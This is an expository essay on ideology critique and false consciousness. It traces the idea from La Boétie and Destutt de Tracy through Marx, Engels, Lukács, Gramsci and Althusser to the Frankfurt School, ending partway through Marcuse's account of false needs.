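# Ideology critique, false consciousness and the debunking of values that serve the powerful

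## What does it mean to call a value ideological?

Ideology critique is a kind of social criticism. Its practitioners argue that a belief or value most people in a society share deserves less trust than it gets, because it helps keep certain people in power and is widely held partly for that reason. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels gave the argument its best-known form in the 1840s. The German philosophers of the Frankfurt School reworked it in the twentieth century, and some English-speaking philosophers have taken it up again over the past two decades or so. Its targets have included religious doctrine, the idea that workers and employers bargain as equals, and beliefs about what women are naturally suited for.

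Aytac and Rossi (2023), in *Ideology Critique without Morality*, imagine a patriarchal society where nearly everyone believes that "father has everyone's best interests at heart". The belief helps fathers stay in charge, since few people resist a ruler they think is on their side. Most people believe it because fathers taught it to them. Something seems wrong here, but it could be at least four different things, and much confusion about ideology comes from treating them as the same.

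The simplest complaint is that the belief is false because fathers look after themselves first. Anyone can check this by watching who eats first and who gets a doctor when ill. The same kind of evidence might instead show that the fathers of this society really are devoted to their families, in which case the complaint fails. But acting on a belief about society can create evidence for it. If families school only their sons because they think men handle affairs better, men will soon do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) gives a more realistic example, in which police who expect to find drugs on Black motorists stop more of them, make more drug arrests, and then cite the arrests as proof.

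Aytac and Rossi press another complaint, that people hold the belief for bad reasons. They compare the father to a scholar who referees her own manuscript. She may be the best judge of her work, and her verdict may be right, but an editor would be reckless to rely on it. Psychologists have also found that people tend to believe information that suits their own group, which makes a father's word on the goodness of fathers less reliable than his word on most things. This complaint does not depend on the belief being false, and the existence of good evidence does little to answer it. A daughter may have seen her father go hungry so that she could eat, but if she believes in his devotion only because he told her to, her belief does not rest on that evidence.

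Calling a value ideological may also mean that it harms the people who hold it. A daughter who believes that fathers know best may let hers choose her husband or keep her wages, and end up worse off than a more suspicious sister. Such harm is distinct from falsity, since many false beliefs do their holders no harm. It also differs from injustice. A son who expects to become a father may benefit from the same belief. If there is something wrong with his holding it, it is that the belief makes him a party to the mistreatment of his sisters.

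The last complaint is that the belief exists because it serves fathers. The belief plainly keeps fathers in charge, but the critic also claims that this effect is why the belief exists, so that it would fade if it stopped being useful to fathers. Philosophers call this a functional explanation, one that explains why something exists or persists by its effects. To support it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the critic has to describe a mechanism that keeps useful beliefs going and lets useless ones disappear. Perhaps fathers repeat the saying and punish children who scoff at it. They need not be cynical, since a father who sincerely believes in his own benevolence will teach it more warmly. Without such a mechanism, the fit between the belief and the fathers' interests could be a coincidence.

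Establishing one of these complaints does not establish the others. Records of how households spend their money help show whether fathers are benevolent, but are little evidence of how children came to think so. Raymond Geuss, whose 1981 book shaped the modern discussion, sorted the possible faults into three families. Aytac and Rossi think that bad grounds are enough, and that a critic can leave open both whether the belief is true and whether patriarchy is unjust.

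### The vocabulary

"Ideology" has two main senses. In the descriptive sense, an ideology is any outlook a group shares, and calling it one doesn't imply that anything is wrong with it. The historian G. D. H. Cole used the word this way after the First World War when he wrote that socialism was becoming the "official ideology" of the British Labour movement (quoted in Kurunmäki and Marjanen, *How Ideology Became Isms*). In the critical sense, ideology means shared beliefs, values or practices that are defective in some way and help to sustain a social order. Ideology critique is criticism that shows a shared outlook to be ideological in this second sense.

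Both parts of the critical definition matter. Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, points out that the old belief that comets foretell misfortune was false and had large political consequences. He adds that a government too stingy to fund research into cattle disease may leave the public with false beliefs that have a political cause. He would call neither case ideological, because an ideological error must regularly help to hold a social order together.

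Critics often call the defect "false consciousness", meaning beliefs, values or attitudes that, because of the holder's social situation, are mistaken, held for the wrong reasons or contrary to the holder's interests. Some writers use the phrase more narrowly. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, apply it to beliefs that misrepresent the social facts. Aytac and Rossi also take it to mean false belief about society, and say they can do without it. Rosen uses it more widely. He imagines a people with no astronomy who believe that the earth circles the sun because the sun stands for their king and subjects ought to revolve around a king. Their belief is true, but their reasons have nothing to do with the sky, and Rosen counts it as at least a candidate for ideology. By that standard, the children who believe in their father on his own say-so suffer from false consciousness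 even if he deserves their trust. The dispute over whether critics need the notion is therefore partly about what the phrase means.

A legitimating belief is a belief that an arrangement of power is rightful, for instance that the father ought to decide where the family lives. Belief in his good intentions helps make this seem reasonable.

Debunking a belief or value means weakening its standing by explaining why people hold it. A critic who does this always risks committing the genetic fallacy, which is inferring that a claim is false merely from how people came to hold it. Someone who argues "Fathers taught you this, so it is false" commits the fallacy. A critic can avoid it by arguing only that the fathers' teaching is a poor reason to believe the claim. That conclusion is much more modest, and philosophers disagree about how much a critic can establish with it.

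### Can a value be false?

So far the example has been a belief about what fathers are like. A related value is that a good daughter obeys her father. Observing households cannot show that this value is false, because it concerns how daughters ought to behave, not how they do. Rosen thinks it very unlikely that ideology consists mainly of factual beliefs, and expects to find it in values, forms of cultural expression, and perhaps people's sense of who they are. If he is right, factual beliefs, which are easier to criticise because observation can show them to be false, are the unimportant cases.

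A critic can sometimes challenge a value by disputing the factual beliefs that support it. If a daughter says she should obey her father because fathers know more of the world, the critic can check whether that is true. But she may instead say that obedience is simply what a daughter owes, which gives the critic no factual claim to dispute.

Rosen himself suggests that a value is "false", in his stretched sense of the word, when holding it goes against the interests of the people who hold it. But those interests are hard to identify. A woman brought up to prize obedience will want an obedient life, so by her present standards the value serves her well. The critic has to appeal to her real interests rather than her stated wishes, meaning what she would want for herself if she were adequately informed and free, and then explain how anyone could know what those are. Under this test alone, too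 many values would also count as false. A servant's honesty costs him money and protects his master's silver, yet few people would call it a defect in him.

One could instead hold that values can be wrong. Sally Haslanger, the most influential recent English-speaking critic, thinks that there are moral truths, such as that slavery is wrong, and that a critic may rely on them. If so, "daughters must obey" can be mistaken in much the same way as a belief about comets. Aytac and Rossi object that power is especially likely to have shaped moral convictions, including the critic's own. They prefer to ask how people came to hold a value rather than judge its content, and this question applies as easily to values as to factual beliefs.

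That approach has a limitation, which they accept. Suppose one man supports absolute monarchy because his schoolmasters drilled it into him, and another because he found the argument of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* convincing. Exposing the schoolmasters' influence undermines only the first man's support for the king. Similarly, showing that fathers instilled the duty of obedience removes one reason for thinking that daughters have this duty, but it doesn't show that they don't.

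### The puzzle of voluntary servitude

Ideology critique is meant to explain why people put up with being ruled badly. Without that aim, it would be a minor branch of the study of error.

The question is older than the word "ideology". Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student who later became a judge in Bordeaux, asked it around 1550 in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which Harry Kurz translated into English in 1942. La Boétie wanted to know why whole nations suffer under a single tyrant whose only power is the power they give him. He set aside conquest, since there is nothing odd about yielding to a stronger army. He also rejected cowardice. Two men may fear one, and possibly ten may, but when a million men and a thousand cities fail to resist one man, who is often feeble himself, fear of him cannot be the reason. La Boétie found their submission even stranger because resistance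 would take so little. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote. People did not have to fight the tyrant, only to stop supplying him with soldiers, spies and money.

He gives two kinds of answer. The first is custom. The first generation submits to force, but their children have known nothing else and obey willingly. People learn to swallow servitude without finding it bitter, as King Mithridates trained himself to drink poison. The second answer, in the last part of the *Discourse*, is that people obey because they profit from it, which has little to do with their opinions. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until millions are tied to the tyrant. Only the first answer is a forerunner of the theory of ideology. Obedience looks much the same from outside whether it comes from habit,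 conviction, a share in the spoils or fear of the neighbours, so the fact that people comply doesn't show that they think their rulers rightful.

Four centuries later, the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich (1946) put the question in terms that social theorists still quote, in *Ideology as Material Power*, the opening chapter of his *The Mass Psychology of Fascism*. Marxists had expected the economic crisis in Germany around 1930 to drive impoverished workers to the left. Instead, by Reich's figures, the Nazi vote rose from 800,000 in 1928 to 13 million in the summer of 1932, and about 3 million of the party's 6.4 million voters in 1930 were working people. Reich concluded that his comrades had been asking the wrong question. They needed to explain why most hungry people do not steal and most exploited people do not strike, since nobody needs a special theory to understand those who do.

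Reich's version of the problem is harder than La Boétie's in one respect. La Boétie's subjects merely keep obeying, which inertia might explain, but many of Reich's workers voted for a movement that he thought would make their lives worse. Inertia does not explain those votes, and Reich looked for their cause in how upbringing forms people's characters.

Rosen thinks the whole point of having a concept of ideology is to explain a puzzle. Oppressive regimes typically serve a few at the expense of the many, yet the many very often don't overthrow them, though it seems they could. The theory's defenders reply that the ruled accept their rulers as legitimate, against their own interests, and that this happens without anyone setting out to trick them, because the society itself tends to produce the beliefs it needs to survive. In the household, this would mean that wives and grown children, who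 outnumber the father, go along with him because they believe in him, and that a society run by fathers reliably produces people who do. Rosen accepts that the puzzle is real but rejects this solution. Others doubt that there is much of a puzzle. Lorna Finlayson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, finds nothing mysterious in the fact that fearful, hopeful, badly informed people often fail to overthrow an oppressive order they were born into.

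### From a science to an insult

The word "ideology" originally named an intended remedy for the kind of error it now describes. According to Kurunmäki and Marjanen, the French philosopher Antoine Destutt de Tracy coined it in 1796 for a new "science of ideas" that would trace all human thinking back to sensation. He classed this science as a part of zoology. *The Insidious Ambiguity of "Ideology"* (McGrath, 2024) recounts that he expected it to replace theology as the highest form of knowledge and provide the foundation for every other field, including the art of regulating society.

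Ideology, as Destutt de Tracy conceived it, was meant partly to explain error. He held that each perception is true taken by itself, and that we go wrong because the will leads us to see what we would like to see and overlook what is inconvenient. In his view, some of our sentiments guide us well, while others form in us "a false and blind consciousness" that takes us further from reason and so from happiness. Ideology would teach people to tell the two kinds apart, and he and his allies hoped to build a national system of schooling on it.

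The phrase sounds like the later one, and the ideas overlap, since both involve wishful thinking. But Destutt de Tracy was describing a weakness that anybody might have and a good teacher might correct. He would have sent the children in the father's household to a better school, and he had no particular reason to ask who gained from their mistake.

Napoleon turned the word "ideology" into a term of abuse. He had been a patron of Destutt de Tracy's circle, but he broke with them around 1800, and by 1801 he was complaining in public of "windbags and ideologues" who opposed every existing authority. His reasons were political, since the group's materialism offended Catholics, whose support he wanted. In 1812 he told the Council of State that he blamed France's misfortunes on ideology, a "shadowy metaphysics" whose adherents tried to deduce laws from first causes when they should have consulted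 the human heart and the lessons of history. The insult spread beyond France. In 1804 a German writer lumped ideology together with Jacobins and terrorists, and in 1813 John Adams wrote to Thomas Jefferson that Napoleon's word perfectly expressed his own opinion of the revolutionaries' project.

An ideologue in Napoleon's sense is a dreamer who wants to rebuild society out of a theory. The father in the example is nearly the opposite, since he wants everything to stay as it is. People still use the word in both ways, often in the same argument. Marx took notes on Destutt de Tracy's *Elements of Ideology* in 1844, so he knew the word as the name of a science as well as an insult. He and Engels used it, as Napoleon had, against people who overrated the power of ideas, but they went further than Napoleon by asking how such people come to think as they do and which class their ideas serve.

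## What did Marx, Engels and Lukács say about ruling ideas and false consciousness?

Marx and Engels never set out a theory of ideology. Later writers assembled one from an abandoned manuscript, a preface, a private letter and a few chapters of *Capital*, and it is far from clear that these texts are all about the same thing.

### The ideas of the ruling class

The most quoted passage comes from *The German Ideology*, which Marx and Engels wrote in 1845 and 1846 against the Young Hegelians, a group of German philosophers who hoped to free people by criticising their false ideas. "The ideas of the ruling class are in every epoch the ruling ideas," they wrote. They argued that the class that controls material production also controls "the means of mental production", so the ideas of people who lack those means are generally subject to that class.

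One of their examples is the separation of powers, which people come to regard as an "eternal law" when a king, an aristocracy and a bourgeoisie (the class that owns capital) are competing for control and none has won. On this account, the doctrine reflects a temporary stalemate, but its supporters mistake it for a permanent truth about good government.

Marx and Engels do not suggest that anyone plans this. The ruling class has its own division of labour, in which some members make a living by perfecting the class's illusions about itself. The rest are too busy running things to do more than accept these illusions. The two groups may even quarrel, but they stop when something threatens the class as a whole.

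They also explain why ruling ideas tend to sound universal. A class trying to take power needs allies, so it must present its own interest as everybody's. At first this claim is partly true. When the French bourgeoisie overthrew the aristocracy, many workers could rise, though only by becoming bourgeois themselves. The claim becomes false as the new rulers' interests separate from everyone else's.

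Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the missing theory of ideology*, points out that Marx and Engels don't say in this passage what the means of mental production are, whether schools, free time, protection from censorship or something else. They also don't argue that whoever owns the factories must control these things too. Even complete control would not guarantee belief, since an absolute monarch has power over his court musicians without ruling them musically. Marx and Engels themselves allow that revolutionary ideas appear once there is a revolutionary class, so the control has limits. The claim that rulers' ideas prevail also doesn't show that those ideas are false. In the patriarchal household, the father's control of his children's schooling would explain what they hear, but not why they believe it or whether it is wrong.

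The political theorist William Clare Roberts, in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, thinks that readers have expected too much of the passage. He takes control over ideas to mean control over presses, libraries and universities, together with censorship, illiteracy and the exhaustion of people who work all day. He also denies that the ruling ideas are what Marx and Engels call ideology. In his reading, they use the word for the belief that ideas rule the world, which leads philosophers to think that better teaching will set people free. He reasons that if workers' own beliefs kept them subjugated, the Young Hegelians would have been right.

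The surrounding text gives Roberts some support, since Marx and Engels spend much of it mocking historians who take every epoch at its word, when any shopkeeper can distinguish what a man professes to be from what he is. But they don't use "ideology" as narrowly as he proposes. McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, quotes a line from the same manuscript in which the bourgeoisie, through its "sanctimonious and hypocritical ideology", expresses its particular interests as universal ones, so the word plainly covers ideas that serve a class there.

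### Whose consciousness is false?

Marxists took the phrase "false consciousness" from *Engels to Franz Mehring*, a letter Engels wrote to the socialist historian in July 1893, ten years after Marx's death. Engels described ideology as a process that a "so-called thinker" carries out consciously, but with a false consciousness. The thinker doesn't know the real motives that drive him, so he imagines others. He works on ideas inherited from earlier thinkers, assumes that they came from pure thought, and never looks for a cause outside thought.

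Engels had theologians, philosophers, lawyers and economists in mind. They saw Luther's victory over the official Catholic religion as an event within theology, and Adam Smith's victory over the mercantilists, who wanted the state to manage trade, as the late discovery of something that had always been true. Engels joked that if they were right, Richard the Lionheart could have saved Europe five hundred years of misery by introducing free trade instead of going on crusade. Engels himself thought Smith's doctrine won because economic life had changed.

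In this account, the person with the false consciousness is an educated man who misunderstands why he thinks as he does, rather than a deceived worker. His doctrine may still be true. An economist who has no idea why free trade appeals to him may be right about tariffs. Engels's account is therefore closest to the complaint that people hold a belief for bad reasons, though he adds that the holder mistakes those reasons for good ones.

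Engels also admitted that he and Marx had concentrated on deriving political and legal notions from economic facts and had neglected "the ways and means by which these notions, etc., come about". Critics later made this omission one of their main objections to the whole theory. But Engels rejected the charge that he and Marx denied ideas any effect on history. He replied that once economic conditions have produced an idea, it can act on its surroundings and even on its own causes.

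### Do the accounts fit together?

Baumann finds three accounts of ideology in Marx and thinks it an open question whether they are compatible. One comes from the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), where Marx describes a society's economic structure as the foundation of a legal and political "superstructure" and says that people's social existence determines their consciousness. Another concerns the rulers' ideas. The third concerns false consciousness, which Baumann locates in the ruling class's illusion that its own interest is the common interest.

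The account of the superstructure is hard to reconcile with that of ruling ideas. If social position shapes how people think, then landlords, factory owners and labourers should think differently, and a class society should contain several outlooks. Yet Marx and Engels hold that one outlook dominates. The preface also leaves open whether social conditions cause true or false beliefs about society.

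The other two accounts combine more easily. Rulers come to believe that what is good for them is good for everyone, perhaps through ordinary self-serving bias, and they spread the belief through the schools and presses they control. That would explain why the belief is false and why so many people hear it, but not why the people it harms accept it.

McCarney doubts that Marx was trying to explain where ideology comes from. He thinks Marx called ideas ideological because of the side they served in the class struggle. His evidence is Marx's treatment of two English economists, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo. Marx thought that Malthus bent his conclusions to please the aristocracy, and that Ricardo scrupulously followed the argument wherever it led. But Marx also thought that Ricardo's conclusions mostly served industrial capitalists, so McCarney concludes that both men's work counts as ideology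 in Marx's sense. If McCarney is right, showing that an idea is ideological tells us very little about its merits. Marx still had to show where Ricardo went wrong, and according to McCarney he regularly combined a social explanation of a doctrine with detailed criticism of its content.

### Commodities, wages and fairness

*Capital* (1867) describes a different kind of illusion, which arises from buying and selling without a class of thinkers to produce it. A tailor learns from a falling price that coats have stopped selling. The price looks like a property of the coats, like their weight, but it results from what many people are making and buying. Marx calls this "commodity fetishism". People's relations with one another appear to them as relations between things, and the things seem to have power over the people who made them.

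Marx never calls commodity fetishism ideology, although later writers often treat it as his best example. No ruling class has to teach it, and understanding it doesn't make it go away. A tailor who understands it still has to lower his prices when the market price falls. Marx compares the discovery to that of the gases that make up air, which didn't change the air.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx describes a similar illusion about wages. He distinguishes labour-power, the worker's capacity to work, from labour, just as a machine is distinct from the work it performs. The worker sells his labour-power, and its value is what it costs to keep him. Suppose this is 3 shillings a day, and six hours of labour create 3 shillings of value. The employer pays the worker 3 shillings for a twelve-hour day, in which he creates 6 shillings of value. The worker has received the full value of what he sold,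 and the employer keeps the other 3 shillings.

Every hour looks paid because the worker and the employer have agreed on 3 shillings for a twelve-hour day. A serf could see which days he worked for himself and which for his lord, because he did the two kinds of work at different times and in different places. All of a slave's work, by contrast, looks unpaid, even the hours that cover his own keep. Marx notes that a London newspaper, the *Morning Star*, protested during the American Civil War that slaves worked for nothing, and he suggests that it compare the daily cost of a slave with that of a free workman in the East End.

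The arrangement misleads both sides. The worker always gives twelve hours, so any rise or fall in his wage looks to him like a change in the price of his work. The employer explains his profit as the result of buying cheap and selling dear. The impression is strengthened because wages come after the work, like payment for a finished article, and rise with the length of the day. This partly explains how such a belief comes about. But the explanation does not depend on the belief being useful to employers, since people would make the same mistake if nobody gained by it.

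Employers gain when workers believe they have been paid for the whole day, because those workers can then complain only about the rate. Marx traces both parties' legal notions, and their illusions about liberty, to the appearance that the whole day is paid. Elsewhere in *Capital* he sarcastically calls the labour market "a very Eden of the innate rights of man". Buyer and seller are free there because they contract of their own will, and equal because each gives the other something of equal value. Marx accepts both descriptions of the bargain itself, but he thinks it is an illusion to judge the whole relationship by the bargain, because the unpaid hours are worked later, inside the factory.

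He treats "equal right" in much the same way in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875 about the platform of the German socialists. If everyone receives goods in proportion to hours worked, the same standard applies to all, but a weak worker with four children ends up far poorer than a strong one with none. Marx concludes that an equal standard applied to unequal people produces unequal results, not that equality is worthless. Moorby argues in *Who is this man who is distinct from this citizen?* that Marx's target in *Capital* is rights as they operate in exchange, and that he saw the winning of rights as an important victory in the struggle for freedom. Marx's readers still dispute whether he also thought capitalism unjust.

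The arithmetic of the wage example depends on the labour theory of value, the doctrine that the labour needed to make a commodity determines its value. Few economists now accept it, and without it there is no obvious way to divide the day into six paid hours and six unpaid ones. But one can still make the weaker criticism that calling the contract free draws attention away from the fact that someone who owns nothing has to sell his working time to somebody.

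### Lukács and the thoughts that workers ought to have

György Lukács, a Hungarian philosopher, joined the Communist Party in 1918 and served as education commissioner in the revolutionary government that ruled Hungary for 133 days in 1919. He wrote *History and Class Consciousness* (1923) partly in exile, after revolutions had failed across central Europe. He could not have drawn on the passage about ruling ideas in *The German Ideology*, which was still unpublished. He had read Lenin, who argued in *What Is to Be Done?* that workers left to themselves would get only as far as trade unionism, and that socialist ideas had to come to them from outside.

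In a passage McCarney quotes, Lukács defined class consciousness as the thoughts and feelings that people would have if they could fully assess their situation, the interests arising from it, and how both bear on the whole structure of society. He called this consciousness "imputed" because the theorist attributes it to a class based on the class's position. A Budapest metalworker in 1919 might have wanted better pay and a secure job, but Lukács imputed to the working class the view that workers must abolish wage labour. He distinguished class consciousness both from what individual workers think and from what workers think as a mass, so asking metalworkers for their opinions couldn't refute this.

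Lukács's idea of imputed class consciousness resembles the idea of real interests, applied to a whole class. He imputed to a class only what was possible at a given stage of history, which makes the idea less arbitrary than it may sound. McCarney notes that what was possible would not always be socialism.

False consciousness now meant the gap between what workers thought and what they would think if they understood their position. Engels had used the phrase for scholars who did not know their own motives, but after Lukács, Marxists could apply it to workers who did not know their own interests. Lukács applied the idea of imputed consciousness to every class, and he thought the bourgeoisie was in an ideological crisis of its own. But he gave only the workers the task of consciously remaking society, because he thought their place in production let them see it as a whole. Whether the revolution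 succeeded or failed therefore depended on whether they came to understand their position.

### Gramsci and Althusser

Two later Marxists moved away from this picture. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom the Fascist government imprisoned in 1926, asked how a ruling class wins agreement, and called leadership by agreement "hegemony". Baumann lists some of what Gramsci thought contributed to it, including prestige, trust, the press and even the choice of street names. Roberts emphasises material gains, which a ruling class must provide or at least convincingly appear to provide. A worker who supports his employers because his pay keeps rising is responding to something real, so this kind of consent doesn't require a false belief. Gramsci also treated ideology as a terrain. Marx had written of ideological forms "in which" people become conscious of social conflict and fight it out. In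 Gramsci's Italian translation, they do so "on" that terrain. Baumann thinks Gramsci saw the problem clearly but didn't explain how things like prestige and street names produce willing agreement.

The French philosopher Louis Althusser, writing around 1970, went further and argued that ideology helps make people who they are. Teachers, priests and officials address someone as a pupil, a believer or a citizen, and she takes on the role by answering. Althusser called this "interpellation". In Roberts's example, a speaker who asks "Can I talk to you, woman-to-woman?" tells the listener both who she is and how she should respond. On this view, people have no undistorted self for a critic to free, and the critic also acts within some ideology. Many readers objected that such people could never rebel, because society would always produce the obedient members it needed. The sociologist Göran Therborn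 answered that many ideologies compete for the same people, and that employees may see themselves quite differently from how their boss sees them.

### Can Lukács's notion be defended?

Roberts prefers this second line of thought. In 2024 the philosopher Jensen Suther replied to his attack on Lukács in *Marxism as Idealism?* The two agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Roberts thinks that any movement of the oppressed has to distinguish what its members want now from their interest in being free. Workers who fight for socialism risk their jobs and homes for something distant and uncertain, so they have good reasons to avoid the fight. He says that words like "scab" and "stooge" are the everyday names for people with false consciousness.

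Roberts objects to what Lukács built on this. Roberts thinks freedom matters because it lets people live as they see fit, whereas Lukács made it the purpose of life, to which revolutionaries should sacrifice everything else. Lukács also wrote as though there were one correct socialist position, and as though anyone who asked how class consciousness determines what to do showed by asking that they lacked it. Roberts concludes that Lukács, and the Frankfurt School after him, made the mistake of trying to free people by correcting their ideas, which Marx and Engels had mocked the Young Hegelians for doing.

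Suther thinks Roberts's alternative is the weaker position. He argues that if institutions make people what they are, adding rival institutions only creates more ways to shape people, and gives nobody a reason to support one institution over another. Roberts also holds that domination is a neutral fact, which becomes good or bad only in light of a person's other commitments. Suther objects that this would make opposing domination a matter of taste. Roberts has at least a partial answer, since he thinks domination burdens people's other plans whatever those plans are. It is less clear why, on his view, anyone should object to the domination of strangers.

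Suther denies that Lukács's imputed consciousness is an outside standard. Lukács wrote that workers must overcome the conflict between their momentary interests and their final goal "inwardly", which Suther takes to mean that the immediate interest leads to the larger one. His example is the trade-union motto "a fair day's wages for a fair day's work", which Marx wanted workers to replace with a call to abolish the wages system. Suther argues that workers cannot get fair wages under capitalism, so those who seriously pursue them will find that they need something more radical. More basically, he says, workers want to lead lives of their own, and having to work for a wage prevents this. Class consciousness would then mean knowing what workers must do to get what they already want.

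How well this works depends on what a particular worker wants. If "fair" means the full value of what she produces, then by Marx's account no employer could pay it and make a profit. If she means decent pay for a reasonable day, many workers have obtained that under capitalism, and Baumann observes that capitalist societies have become much better at absorbing opposition than Marx expected. Suther can reply that the worker's more basic desire is for a self-determined life. Some workers would say so themselves, and for them Lukács's theory is advice about how to achieve it. If a worker would not say so, the theorist has imputed that desire to her as well.

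## How did the Frankfurt School criticise needs and values that people sincerely hold?

The workers Lukács wrote about were poor. By the early 1960s, many workers in the United States and West Germany had a car, a television set and paid holidays. A critic could not accurately say that capitalism was starving these workers, who seemed to want what they had and more of it.

The Frankfurt School was a group of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute for Social Research, which opened in Frankfurt in the 1920s and spent the Nazi years in exile, mostly in New York. Its members were already asking before the war why people stop protesting. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory of Society*, Jürgen Habermas lists the social psychology behind "the cessation of protest" among the six themes that dominated the institute's work until the early 1940s.

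Earlier radicals had a simpler explanation. In 1832 the Englishman William Benbow attributed the people's submission to "want of knowledge of their own worth and power", and Roberts traces to this the idea that false consciousness preserves domination. If Benbow was right, a pamphlet informing people of their power might help. But it would do little for a woman who already knows her own power and would rather have a bigger refrigerator. Her critic has to find fault with something she sincerely wants or values, and explain whose standard it fails to meet.

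### Horkheimer and the meaning of "productive"

Max Horkheimer became the institute's director in 1930. His essay *Traditional and Critical Theory*, which appeared in German in 1937 and in English in 1972, contrasts two ways of studying society. A traditional theory is a system in which a few basic propositions yield many others, which the scientist then checks against the facts. For example, the scientist might expect q when circumstances a, b, c and d hold, but r when d is missing. Horkheimer accepted this method and thought people would always need it to deal with nature. He objected to scientists who took it for the whole of knowledge and left the goals of their research to others. Such scientists may care about politics as voters, but they keep it separate from their scientific work.

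Horkheimer wanted critical theorists to distrust the meanings that words like "useful", "productive" and "valuable" have in the existing social order. For example, a researcher may correctly find that rest breaks make factory workers more productive, but "productive" here means turning out more saleable goods per hour, a meaning the researcher has borrowed from the factory's owners. People created the division of labour and could arrange it differently, so a theorist should not treat it as a fact of nature.

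Horkheimer's way of thinking can apply to values that people hold sincerely. A worker who takes pride in her productivity may be right about how much she produces, but Horkheimer would still question the standard by which she counts as a good worker.

He then needed a standard of his own, and appealed to the idea of a society reasonably organised to meet the needs of the whole community. He thought this idea was implicit in human work, but did not claim to have learned it from the workers. He wrote that their situation was "no guarantee of correct knowledge", and that a party or its leaders could not guarantee it either. He scorned intellectuals who revered whatever workers happened to think, because he believed this left the workers blinder and weaker than they had to be. He added that nobody would need the theory if theorists and workers never disagreed.

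Like Lukács, Horkheimer attributed to people aims they did not express. He wrote that most people share the concerns of critical thought but don't recognise them as their own. He gave readers no way to check this in advance, remarking that the proof of the pudding is in the eating and that the eating was still to come.

Another suggestion in the essay avoids some of this difficulty. Horkheimer proposed taking seriously the ideas the bourgeoisie uses to explain its own order, such as free exchange and the harmony of interests. He thought these ideas contradict that order when followed to their logical conclusion. A critic who argues this way does not have to attribute hidden aims to anyone, because the critic judges the order by ideas that people already profess.

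### Adorno and the promise of equal exchange

Theodor Adorno, Horkheimer's closest collaborator, made this the core of his account of ideology. In a 1954 essay, *Contribution to the Theory of Ideology*, he described ideology as consciousness that is "objectively necessary and at the same time false". By "necessary" he meant that a society tends to produce it by working as it does. People who spend their lives buying and selling will come to think of justice as a fair trade, even if no one teaches them to.

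Adorno thought that ideas such as freedom, humanity and justice can be true in themselves, and that they become ideology when people treat them as already realised. The value may be perfectly good, but the belief that society lives up to it is false, which a critic can investigate. The blog post *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* reports that Raymond Geuss reads the whole group similarly, as criticising ideologies for being delusions and not for being nasty or immoral.

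In *Prisms*, a collection published in English in 1967, Adorno distinguished two ways of criticising a culture. Transcendent criticism judges it from outside. He thought this outside position was a fiction, since critics grow up in the society they judge. In his view, those who claim to stand outside usually rely on some idea of a "natural" life, which they also got from their society. He also found transcendent criticism dangerous, because Soviet officials had dismissed all bourgeois culture as ideology and used that dismissal as a pretext for terror. Immanent criticism holds a society to its own ideals. Adorno preferred it, but he thought it still needed some distance, because someone wholly absorbed in a culture would not notice where it fails.

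His model case was free and equal exchange. Defenders of the market say that nobody has to accept an offer and that each side gets equal value for what it gives. Werner Bonefeld, in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Political Economy*, asks how £100 can become £120 when everyone has paid the going price, and answers with Marx's account of unpaid labour. If that account is right, the exchange is less equal than its defenders claim.

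Unlike that part of the criticism, the part about freedom does not need the labour theory of value. An exchange is supposed to be free because either side can refuse it. The critic points out that when an employer and a worker fail to agree, the employer is short of one worker for a week or two, while the worker cannot pay the rent. Bonefeld (2026) quotes the explanation that the worker accepts the conditions only because he has nothing but his labour-power to sell. By the defender's own test, then, the exchange is much freer for the employer than for the worker. Someone who sincerely values free exchange therefore has a reason to want workers to be able to refuse bad offers. The argument does not settle whether that requires decent unemployment pay or, as Adorno believed, a different kind of economy.

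The defender may reply that "free" only ever meant free from force and fraud, and that the contract therefore meets the ideal. The critic then has to show that people who praised free labour valued more than this, perhaps a labourer's power to leave a bad master. But those people may disagree about what the ideal means, and the more the critic has to choose between their interpretations, the less the critic can claim to be judging the contract only by their standard.

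Critics who compare a society's claims with its practice must also show that it breaks its promises systematically. The sociologist Claus Offe describes this requirement in a passage that Habermas quotes in *Legitimation Crisis*. If one employer falsifies a time sheet, he breaks the rules of exchange but doesn't discredit them. Workers' weak bargaining position gives stronger grounds for criticism, because it recurs wherever people who own nothing have to find a job.

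Immanent criticism also needs an ideal to work with. Adorno thought it useless against Nazi doctrine, because he believed that nobody took the doctrine seriously, including its authors, who used it to threaten people and to test what people would put up with. He thought critics should instead ask who gained from the doctrine and why people responded to it. A similar difficulty arises with sincere believers in inequality. A father who claims to rule for everyone's good has made a promise that his daughters can hold him to. If he claims only that daughters must obey, and they do, the household lives up to its ideal and an immanent critic finds nothing wrong.

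Adorno feared that the rich societies of the 1950s were becoming hard to criticise for another reason. He argued that films, magazines, radio and television no longer defended the social order with ideals. Instead, they showed people the life they already led and presented it as the way to live, a message he parodied as "become what you are". If so, critics could no longer accuse society of failing to live up to the ideals it professed. Adorno still thought that people half saw through this message and could free themselves from it with a small mental effort. But in the same essay he described mass culture as a closed system that hardly anyone escapes, and if he was right about that, it is hard to see where the effort would come from.

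Even so, Adorno refused to blame people for what they bought. He wrote in *Prisms* that critics who complain of materialism attack people's desire for consumer goods when they should attack the society that withholds those goods from them.

### Marcuse's false needs

Herbert Marcuse, another member of the institute in exile, was much more willing to criticise the desire itself. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) divided needs into true and false ones. He became one of the world's best-known philosophers over the following decade. People often called him the guru of the New Left, a title he rejected, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse*.

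Marcuse calls a need false if particular social interests impose it on a person to repress him and it helps to perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He counts as false most of the common needs to relax, to have fun, to consume as advertisements suggest, and to love and hate what others love and hate. In his view, only the needs for food, clothing and housing, at the level a society can attain, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

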